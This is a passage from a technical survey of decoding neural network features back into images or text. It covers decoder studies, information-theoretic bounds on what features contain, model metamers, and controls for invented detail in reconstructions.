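A decoder can also read only some of a layer's units. When Schneider and Vlachos trained decoders on about 2% of the units in VGG's last convolutional layer, some classes still came out as recognisable, typical examples, while others came out as faint overlays, such as trainers on top of trousers, because none of the chosen units distinguished those classes. When the decoder read a single unit, one could only guess the class.

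To find out which parts of an image matter, the researchers covered a 12 × 12 pixel square with grey at each of 16 positions and measured how much the readout changed inside the square. For the last VGG layer on clothing, the classifier's accuracy was 78.3% when they covered the square with the largest change and 90.7% when they covered the one with the smallest. When they chose the squares using Grad-CAM, a widely used heat-map method, accuracy was 85.9% in both cases, because Grad-CAM can't locate anything in a layer without spatial positions.

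The measure works less well in early layers because their readouts reproduce the grey square itself, and grey differs more from a white background than from a dark object. So in one picture of a mouse, the most "relevant" square was empty background.

### The ClaDec user study

Schneider and Vlachos recruited 59 people online, most of whom didn't know what deep learning was. Each compared five pictures of clothing with their readouts from the second-to-last VGG layer and described in their own words what the AI had kept and changed. Of the 295 answers, 66% mentioned the overall shape, usually to say that the AI had kept it, 29% mentioned colour or grey tone, and 24% mentioned patterns or texture. The researchers judged 98% of the answers to be valid descriptions.

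The instructions mentioned shape, texture and grey tone, which may have prompted those answers. The participants also never saw the reference readout, so they could not tell the classifier's omissions from the decoder's. This probably didn't matter much for these pictures, because the reference's loss at that layer was about a sixth of the classifier's.

A larger limitation is that participants had to describe the differences between two pictures, which people can do without understanding the classifier. The study shows that untrained people notice many kinds of difference, but unlike the studies of activation maximisation, it doesn't test whether they could then predict what the classifier would do with a new image.

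### Generative decoders and robust classifiers

ClaDec's decoder produces blurred pictures because averaging the possible images minimizes squared error. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by training a generator against a second network, the discriminator, instead of comparing pixels. The generator receives a frozen classifier's 1,000 class scores and 120 random numbers, and outputs an image of 64 × 64 pixels. The discriminator rates pairs, each consisting of an image and a set of class scores. It learns to give high ratings to photographs paired with their own scores and low ratings to generated images, while the generator learns to produce images that get high ratings.

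The rating has the form

D(x, h) = w · Ψ(x) + (Wh) · Ψ(x)

where Ψ(x) is a list of features that the discriminator computes from the image, and w and W are learned weights. The first term rates how natural the image looks and doesn't depend on the scores. The second rates how well the image fits the scores. A perfect picture of a dog would do well on the first term, but badly on the second if the scores came from a photograph of a cello.

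The reconstructions kept the colours, textures and general backgrounds of the original photographs. They often lost the exact positions of objects, their number (of hockey players, for example) and whether the picture was mirrored. Teterwak and colleagues suggest this may be because the classifiers were trained on shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph.

Changing the random numbers shows invariance more directly than blur does. When the scores stayed the same and the random numbers changed, the generator mostly varied an object's pose, size and position. It often mirrored the picture but didn't turn it upside down. However, the generator can leave out a variation if the discriminator never learned to detect it.

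Teterwak and colleagues used this decoder to compare two versions of ResNet-152, a 152-layer classifier. One was trained normally, and the other was adversarially robust, meaning it had also trained on images altered to mislead it. Four people compared reconstructions of 64 photographs and judged the robust version's closer to the original 76.5% of the time. The robust version's reconstructions also had a lower perceptual distance to the original (0.314 against 0.376) and varied less when the random numbers changed.

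Other researchers had already found that optimisation recovers better images from robust classifiers. This could be because robust classifiers have more informative features or because their gradients are more useful. Teterwak and colleagues' generator doesn't use the classifier's gradients, so their result supports the first explanation. It doesn't prove that explanation, because the robust scores might hold the same information as a standard classifier's scores in a form that is easier to decode.

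One experiment shows that class scores can contain information that has no effect on the classification. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as scores of 2.3, 1.3 and 0.3. But when Teterwak and colleagues did this to the robust classifier's scores, the contrast and sharpness of the reconstructions changed. They also found that brightening a photograph shifted the scores systematically. The decoder can therefore show how bright a photograph was, even if the part of the scores that encodes brightness doesn't affect the classification.

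The reconstructions also lost information that affects the classifier's label. When the robust classifier had labelled a photograph correctly, it gave the reconstruction the same label only 54% of the time, compared with 49% for the ordinary classifier. Since the label was already in the scores that the generator received, this information must have been lost in decoding.

The more recent *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) does better on this test. It trains an additional network to steer a pretrained diffusion model with a frozen classifier's features, taken from the last layer that still has spatial positions. Across 10,000 photographs, ResNet50 gave the reconstruction the same label as the original 63% of the time, ConvNeXt 76% and SwinV2 81%.

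Averaging the features over all positions before decoding lowered these figures to between 18% and 23%. The classifiers compute their answers from such averages, so the averages must contain everything needed for the label. The low figures therefore reflect how hard it is to draw a picture without information about where things are.

Neukirch and colleagues also tested each set of reconstructions on the other classifiers. ResNet50 gave pictures made from SwinV2's features the same label as the original images 77% of the time, more often than it did for pictures made from its own features. A high match rate therefore partly reflects general picture quality, not just how faithfully the pictures represent one classifier.

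Similar decoders are now part of image generators. *One Layer Is Enough*, a 2025 paper on adapting pretrained encoders, trains one on frozen features with added noise, using adversarial and perceptual losses. Detail that the decoder invents is useful for generating images, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know what the features contain.

### Comparing two image encoders

Researchers can also use post-hoc decoders to compare networks that aren't classifiers. SigLIP and SigLIP2 are image encoders trained to match pictures with text. Allakhverdov and colleagues froze both and trained decoders with squared error on 115,000 photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. They did this for versions that take images 224, 256, 384 and 512 pixels wide.

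To score a readout, they measured the cosine similarity between its features and the original's, using another encoder to compute both. They did this with CLIP and again with a SigLIP2 model. SigLIP2's readouts were closer to the originals than SigLIP's at every resolution, with p-values below 0.01 in all the tests. The difference is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be small.

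Allakhverdov and colleagues attribute the difference to training. SigLIP learned only to match images and text, while SigLIP2 also learned to write captions, predict hidden parts of images and match its own outputs for other views of an image. This is plausible, since predicting hidden parts of an image requires visual detail. But the training data differed too, because SigLIP used only the English part of a collection and SigLIP2 used a multilingual part. The comparison also can't separate the effects of the added tasks.

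A SigLIP2 judge might favour SigLIP2's readouts because it could be most sensitive to the detail that SigLIP2 preserves. A CLIP judge gave the same ranking, so this bias can't fully explain the ranking.

Readouts also improved with resolution, although the encoders produce one feature for every pixel value at all four sizes. Allakhverdov and colleagues conclude that higher-resolution encoders retain more visual information. The scoring may exaggerate the improvement, because the two judges work with images at most 256 pixels wide, and a blur of a few pixels in a 512-pixel readout largely disappears before they process it.

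### Swapping colours inside the features

Allakhverdov and colleagues also used their decoder to study how the features store colour. They looked for a change to the features that has the same effect as swapping red and blue in the image.

Suppose the features at one position are two numbers, r + b and r − b, where r is the amount of red and b the amount of blue. Swapping the colours leaves r + b unchanged and reverses the sign of r − b. For every image, flipping the sign of the second number therefore has the same effect on the features as swapping the colours. Flipping it twice restores the original features.

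The real features have 768 numbers at each position. Allakhverdov and colleagues took 1,024 photographs, made copies with red and blue swapped, and fitted a 768 × 768 matrix Q that turns the features of each photograph into those of its copy. They required Q to preserve lengths and angles (QᵀQ = I), as a rotation does, and to return the original features when applied twice (QQ = I).

On new photographs, they multiplied the features by Q and decoded the result. The pictures looked almost the same as those decoded from photographs whose colours they had actually swapped. The decoder had trained only on photographs with ordinary colours, so the swapped colours must come from the features rather than from what the decoder had learned about how photographs usually look.

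A matrix fitted without the two requirements on Q still came close to leaving some directions unchanged and reversing the others, as in the example with two numbers, so the requirements didn't force this result.

Another matrix turned the features of greyscale photographs into those of colour photographs. It worked well for skin, grass and sky, whose colours are predictable. The colours can't have come from the greyscale images, so the matrix must have added colours typical of such objects.

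### Decoding features into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a language model's hidden features, or activations, with text in place of pictures. The method, developed at Anthropic, keeps the model under study frozen. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in writing, and another learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

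The two copies train together. The rebuilder minimises the squared error between the original and rebuilt activations, and the writer gets a higher reward when this error is smaller. There is no correct description to compare the text with, so training compares features with features, as in feature inversion by optimisation.

After both copies were first trained on summaries of ordinary text, the rebuilt activations explained about 30–40% of the variance in the originals. Training the two copies together raised this to 60–80%. A score of 0% would mean the rebuilder did no better than always guessing the average activation.

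Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress that this objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. The frozen model can't adapt to its decoder, but the writer and rebuilder can adapt to each other, which brings back the risk of a hidden code. To check for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the rebuilder seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

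The descriptions still contained many false statements about the text the model was reading, and training didn't make these less common. For example, a description for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still explain it wrongly.

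Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results give this some support. They deleted individual statements from the descriptions and measured how much worse the rebuilt activations became. Deleting true statements worsened the reconstruction most on average, but deleting false statements on a related topic worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Even the wrong chronicle's name can help the rebuilder because it still points to Korean history.

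## What a reconstruction shows about information kept or discarded

The quality of a readout is only indirect evidence of what h contains, because a false sentence can help rebuild an activation and a blurred picture can come from features that contain every detail. It is even weaker evidence of how the classifier uses h.

### Four claims about one detail

Suppose a readout shows a bird with a brown patch on its wing. Someone might make any of these claims about the patch:

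- The colour of the patch is present in h.
- This decoder can recover the colour from h.
- A person can see the colour in the readout.
- The classifier uses the colour.

None of the last three follows from the first. Suppose every image has a shape s, a background k and a wing colour c, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The encoder computes h = (s, k, k·c), and the classifier predicts the label from s alone.

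The colour is present in h, because multiplying the second and third numbers gives k·k·c = c. But a linear decoder can only add up weighted features, and each of the three numbers is uncorrelated with the colour, so the best linear decoder draws the same average colour in every picture. A decoder that can multiply two features recovers the colour perfectly, but if the two colours differ by only one brightness level out of 256, a person won't see the difference. The classifier doesn't use the colour, whichever decoder is used, since reversing the sign of the third number reverses the colour and leaves the label unchanged.

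| Claim | Evidence for it | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The detail is present in h | A probe, which is a model trained to predict the detail from h, beats the best guess without h on new images | Another probe might succeed |
| This decoder recovers it | On new images, readouts match the originals in this detail more often than pictures made without h | Another decoder might recover it |
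| A person can see it | People identify the detail from readouts without seeing the originals | A program might still detect it |
| The classifier uses it | Changing the detail in h changes the class scores | The classifier might use a second copy of the detail elsewhere in h |

A detail must be present in h if the classifier uses it or if a decoder recovers it more reliably than guessing would. Seeing the detail in a single reconstruction does not show that h contains it, because the image prior could have supplied it.

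Shu tested whether the network uses the features for its predictions in an experiment separate from inversion. Intervening on the groups of features that most supported a prediction reduced the network's margin for that prediction more than intervening on matched random groups did. This held in all 48 combinations of network, layer and group size. The interventions changed the internal features directly, so the result doesn't depend on how the inverted images look.

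### The least that h must contain

Each layer of an ordinary classifier computes its output only from the output of the layer before. If two photographs produce the same features at layer 3, they also produce the same features at every later layer. Later layers therefore can't add information about the input image.

According to the data processing inequality, processing a representation cannot add information about the input. Mutual information, I(x; h), is the average number of bits that h reveals about x. If h₂ depends on x only through h₁, then I(x; h₂) ≤ I(x; h₁). A readout x̂ computed from h is one more processing step, so I(x; x̂) ≤ I(x; h). This bound still holds when a generator sharpens the readout. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) makes the same point about AI-generated images in science generally. The bound fails only if information about x reaches x̂ by another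 route, such as a ladder network's lateral connections.

Looking up the photographs whose features are closest to h is a simple way to see the loss without a decoder. In examples from *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026), shallow features retrieved images with similar colours and textures, while deep features more often retrieved images of the same class. The retrieved photographs contain no invented detail, but the search can only return what is in the collection.

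The inequality also turns a reconstruction error into a minimum amount of information. Furutanpey and Bunte (2026), in *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding*, use the rate-distortion function, which gives the smallest mutual information that allows an average error of at most D. For a single Gaussian quantity x with variance σ² and squared error, the standard result takes three steps:

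1. Before anyone sees the readout, the uncertainty about x is ½·log₂(2πeσ²).
2. If the average squared error is D, the uncertainty that remains is at most ½·log₂(2πeD), because a Gaussian has the greatest uncertainty of any distribution with a given variance.
3. The difference is the least that the readout reveals about x, and h must reveal at least as much:

I(x; h) ≥ I(x; x̂) ≥ ½·log₂(σ²/D)

With σ² = 1 and D = 0.25, h contains at least ½·log₂(4) = 1 bit about x. With D = 0.0625 it contains at least 2 bits, because each halving of the typical error adds one bit to the minimum.

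The formula doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixels aren't independent Gaussian quantities. A pixel that is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability has a variance of 0.25. For an error of 0.0001, the formula gives 5.6 bits, although one bit is enough to specify the pixel. Adding up the results for different pixels is also wrong. If 100 pixels always have the same value as each other, h may contain only one bit about them, but the sum would be 100 bits.

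A poor reconstruction doesn't set an upper limit on how much information h contains about the image. A decoder that ignores h and always outputs the average image has an error of D = σ², so the formula gives a lower bound of zero bits even if h is a perfect copy of the input. Comparison with a reference autoencoder can make it more plausible that the classifier discarded the missing detail, but it doesn't prove that no decoder could recover that detail from h.

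### Why the total amount can be infinite

It would be simpler to calculate I(x; h) directly and compare layers. For a network without randomness, though, the answer can be infinite.

Suppose x is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and h = x/1000. Anyone who knows h exactly can calculate x to any number of decimal places. Identifying which of eight equal intervals contains x takes 3 bits, and identifying which of 1,024 contains it takes 10. The intervals can be as narrow as we like, so there is no limit to the number of bits h gives about x.

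*Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves that the mutual information between a network's input and output is infinite when both vary continuously and the network computes the output from the input. The review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) reports the same result for continuous inputs and many common types of unit, including sigmoid units.

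Digital photographs have a limited number of brightness levels, so their information is finite, but this barely makes mutual information a more useful measure. If every photograph in a collection produces a slightly different h, then h identifies the photograph exactly, and the mutual information between x and h equals the total information in x. A layer could reach this maximum even if all its readouts were a grey blur.

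*Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) explains that researchers can get a smaller number by adding noise to the features or sorting them into bins. The result then depends on the amount of noise or the bin width. In the example, h lies between 0 and 0.001, so bins of width 0.01 put every value in the same bin and the estimate is 0 bits. If the next layer multiplies h by 1,000, the values fill 100 bins and the estimate rises to 6.6 bits, even though a later layer can't add information. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that such estimates for deterministic networks describe the geometry of the features, such as how spread out they are, not their information content.

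### Information that a given decoder can use

A more practical measure is how much a particular kind of decoder can get out of h. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define this for any family V of predictors, such as all linear ones. The usable information that h provides about a detail y is

I_V(h → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | h)

H_V(y | h) is the lowest average cross-entropy loss, in bits, that any predictor in V can achieve when it receives h, and H_V(y) is the lowest that any can achieve without h.

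In the example with h = (s, k, k·c), every predictor without h has to give each wing colour a probability of ½, for a loss of 1 bit. A linear predictor does no better with h, so its usable information about the colour is zero. A predictor that can multiply features has no loss, so its usable information is 1 bit, even though the total information in h is the same for both.

Usable information can also increase from one layer to the next. If the next layer computes the product of the second and third numbers, a linear predictor can read the colour, and its usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message, which adds no information but makes the message much easier to read. They describe the increase as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, because the processing only makes existing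 information more usable. The disagreement is only about wording, since the inequality concerns total information.

Xu and colleagues show that for linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian spread, the usable information is the variance of y multiplied by R², the share of the variance that the prediction explains. This equals σ² − D, the variance minus the mean squared error. With σ² = 1 and D = 0.25, the decoder explains 75% of the variance. The same subtraction works for a deeper decoder, where the usable information is the error from always predicting the average image minus the decoder's reconstruction error.

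They also prove that researchers can estimate usable information reliably from a limited sample. For typical families, using four times as many examples halves the bound on the error. The bound is looser for more flexible families because they can fit chance patterns in the sample, so large decoders need to be tested on new images.

### A wing patch that fades from the readouts

Furutanpey and Bunte used two similar bird species, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, to test what readouts lose. Both can be bright blue, but the grosbeak has a chestnut patch on its wing. They froze a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and used squared error to train a decoder on each of its last four blocks. In the readouts of their example photographs, the chestnut patch became less visible at later blocks.

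They then trained networks to identify 200 bird species from either the frozen features or the readouts. They trained each version twice and tested it on 30 photographs of each of the two species, counting only which of the two it gave the higher probability. The table averages the two versions.

| Block | Accuracy from features | Accuracy from readouts |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| 14 | 95.8% | 85.8% |
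| 15 | 93.3% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 93.3% | 82.5% |

At block 16, the features still separated the species well, although the patch had faded. Someone who saw only the readouts would probably have overestimated how much the network had discarded.

The test set has only 60 photographs, so the difference at block 16 amounts to six or seven birds, and the fall from 96.7% to 93.3% amounts to two. The features did better than the readouts at every block and in every version, but all these comparisons use the same photographs, so they aren't independent confirmations. The networks that read features and readouts also had different designs, which may explain part of the difference.

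The results also don't show that the patch's colour is still present at block 16, because the species network could have relied on something else, such as the shape of the beak. A probe for the colour itself would be better evidence. Furutanpey and Bunte didn't ask people to identify the birds, so 82.5% is the accuracy of a network trained on thousands of readouts. They also didn't test whether the original ImageNet classifier uses the patch.

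Another of their experiments shows how much information a classifier can keep beyond what its labels require. They trained three classifiers to sort small photographs into 20 broad groups, then trained probes to identify which of 100 narrower classes each photograph belonged to. The probes were right about 62–63% of the time using an early layer, and still about 44–45% of the time using only the 20 final scores. Each group contains five classes, so someone who knew only the correct group would guess the right class 20% of the time.

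### Sampling many images for one h

A blurred readout suggests that h doesn't determine every detail of the image, but it doesn't show what the undetermined details could be. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, sample many sharp images for the same h, so that people can see which details stay the same and which change.

1. They train an autoencoder, which gives each image a code z. One autoencoder can serve several classifiers and layers.
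2. They train an invertible network, which turns z into a set of numbers v, given h. Invertible means that it can also run backwards and compute z exactly from v and h.
3. To read a particular h, they draw several random values of v, run the network backwards to get a code for each, and decode the codes into images.

Training makes v follow the same bell curve whatever h is, so v contains only what h lacks. The loss for each image is ½‖v‖² − log|det J|, plus a constant, where J is the matrix of derivatives of v with respect to z. The first term penalises large values of v, and the second prevents the network from shrinking them all to zero.

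Suppose, for example, that z consists of two numbers, a and b, drawn independently from the same bell curve. If h = a + b, then v can be a − b, apart from its scale. For h = 4, drawing v = 0, 2 and −4 gives (2, 2), (3, 1) and (0, 4). All three samples have the same sum, but the difference between the numbers changes.

Rombach and colleagues applied this to FaceNet, a face recognition network. For each of 100 photographs, they drew 250 samples at several layers. The variation among samples grew roughly exponentially with depth. The pose of the head also varied more freely at deeper layers, which makes sense because a person's identity doesn't depend on which way they are facing. But glasses stayed in place at every layer, which suggests that FaceNet represents them as part of a person's identity. When Rombach and colleagues changed individual properties of the faces, FaceNet's output was particularly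 sensitive to changes in glasses and gender.

They also used the method to show the effect of an adversarial change, a slight alteration that made a ResNet-101 classify a Siamese cat as a mountain lion. They combined v from the original photograph with the features of the altered one, so any difference in the picture had to come from h. The decoded animal looked gradually more like a mountain lion at deeper layers.

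A property that is the same in every sample isn't necessarily in h. All the faces in the training photographs have two eyes, so the samples will have two eyes whatever h contains. One way to check is to generate samples from other images' features. If the property appears there too, it probably comes from the training data. A property can also stay the same because the autoencoder can't produce the alternatives.

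*A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) uses a related network to divide the features into groups that represent different properties. For digits in random colours, the network assigned 19 of an autoencoder's 64 dimensions to colour and 12 to the digit, while for a classifier it assigned 11 to colour and 22 to the digit. These are rough estimates based on correlations between pairs of images, but they fit the expectation that a digit classifier needs less information about colour than an autoencoder does.

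### Metamers that people can't recognise

Rombach and colleagues sample only natural-looking images, but other images can produce the same features. In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look identical to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues made the equivalent for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They used inversion by optimisation to match a photograph's features at one layer, and in the main experiments they applied no penalty to make the images look natural.

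The researchers accepted an image only if its features matched the photograph's far more closely than the features of randomly paired images match each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the photograph. People then chose which of 16 categories each image showed, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

People could recognise images matched at early layers, but recognition fell with depth. At the last layers of all ten standard classifiers, it was close to chance, and many of the images looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. Poor matching didn't explain the drop, because the correlations between the features were often close to 1, and the remaining differences in match quality didn't predict how well people recognised the images.

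This seems to conflict with the recognisable pictures that decoders produce from late layers, but the earlier example in which h is the sum of two pixels shows how both can be correct. If the two pixels are always equal in natural images, the only natural image with h = 4 is (2, 2), and a decoder trained on natural images will reconstruct it perfectly. But (−10, 14) also gives h = 4, so h determines the image only if we know the image is natural. Any claim that h contains a detail therefore depends on which images we consider possible.

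Metamers show more broadly which images the network treats as equivalent. The unrecognisable ones show that these include images no person would put in the same category, but not that h lacks the information needed to tell a photograph of a cat from one of a dog.

A smoothness penalty like Mahendran and Vedaldi's made AlexNet's metamers easier to recognise, but adversarial training of the network helped more. This agrees with the finding that decoders reconstruct photographs better from robust classifiers. Feather and colleagues also found that other networks generally did poorly on the metamers that people recognised poorly. Many of the invariances therefore seem to be specific to one network rather than necessary for recognising objects.

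### Checking for invented details

Some of the clearest evidence about invented details comes from research that reconstructs what people saw from their brain scans. The scan takes the place of h, and a powerful image generator produces the image. The scans are noisy, so the generator has to fill in a lot of the detail.

A basic control is to give the decoder features from a different image. Suppose reconstructions have an average similarity of 0.80 to their originals, and reconstructions made from the wrong features have an average similarity of 0.70 to the same originals. Most of the 0.80 then reflects what photographs have in common, and only the difference of 0.10 comes from having the right features.

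The control has to include every step of the procedure. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined a method whose developers had generated five pictures for each scan and shown the one most similar to the original. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the values at each point of the scans across the test images, removing any connection between a scan and its picture. The results were still convincing when they generated five pictures and kept the one most similar to the original.

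Choosing the best of several reconstructions uses information from the original and makes chance matches common. If one unrelated picture has a 20% chance of looking convincing, the best of five independent ones has a 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% chance.

Kamitani and Shirakawa measure how strongly passing a test supports a reconstruction by dividing the probability of passing when the picture reflects the target by the probability of passing when it doesn't. In their illustration, a genuine reconstruction looks realistic 95% of the time and a spurious one 90% of the time. The ratio is only 1.06, so realism is very weak evidence. If the test is to pick the original out of 100 candidates, a genuine reconstruction might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time, for a ratio of 90.

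This works only if the candidates are similar to one another. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) points out that a typical picture of the right category can score well on many standard measures, and can be enough to identify the original when the other candidates belong to different categories. A test of whether h contains the pattern on a particular dog's coat should therefore use only pictures of dogs as candidates.

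A reconstruction should also be scored with different features from those used to make it. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe pictures made from decoded CLIP features that looked quite unlike their targets. When similarity was measured with CLIP features, the pictures matched their own target better than another image about 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. They did little better than chance when similarity was measured by pixel correlation.

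*BrainBits* (2024) recommends comparing each score with a baseline and a ceiling. The baseline is the score of pictures that the generator produces without useful brain data. The ceiling is the score that the same generator would reach with perfect input features. The baseline was higher than most people would expect, and the ceiling was lower than they would expect on some measures. A high or low score may therefore reflect the generator more than the brain data.

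For classifiers, a related check is to run the readout back through the network. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (2025) steers a diffusion model towards pictures whose features closely match a chosen h. A close match rules out pictures that are inconsistent with h, but the generator can still add any detail that h does not determine.

Unfamiliar inputs are a good test of whether the details in a reconstruction come from the features or from the decoder's training data. When Shirakawa and colleagues used brain scans of people looking at simple geometric shapes, the methods based on text-guided generators produced realistic pictures that looked nothing like the shapes. An older method without such a generator reproduced the shapes accurately, so the scans must have contained the information. An accurate reconstruction of an unfamiliar input is strong evidence that the details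 come from the features, but a poor one is harder to interpret because the decoder may have been unable to use the information they contained.

Inverting an untrained network tests whether details survive because of what the classifier learned. In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) inverted a 19-layer VGG network with random weights, using optimisation without an image prior. They reconstructed images accurately from every convolutional layer. With trained weights, the same method could rarely recover even outlines from the last pooling layer.

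*Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result with a decoder. Reconstruction error rose slowly with depth for an untrained VGG and much faster for a trained one, although for AlexNet the difference was very small at the layer compared. Part of the explanation is the size of VGG's layers, since even the last group outputs 115,200 numbers for an image of about 155,000. Even when both the encoder and the decoder were untrained, object contours were still visible in reconstructions from the first three groups of layers, so a clear outline in a reconstruction is not evidence that the classifier learned to preserve outlines.

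These controls show where a visible detail comes from, but they can't prove that a detail missing from the reconstruction is also missing from h. For that, researchers need two plausible images that differ in the detail and produce practically the same features. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) does this for aerial photographs reduced to a lower resolution. In one example, the condition of some buildings changes while the low-resolution version stays almost the same, so no decoder can recover their condition from it. In another, trying to remove a group of houses without changing the low-resolution version only blurs them. The result isn't a realistic photograph, so a decoder that draws houses there is probably right.

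The same test should work on a classifier. If changing a wing patch from chestnut to blue in a realistic photograph leaves h practically the same, no decoder can reliably recover the patch's colour from h for that bird.
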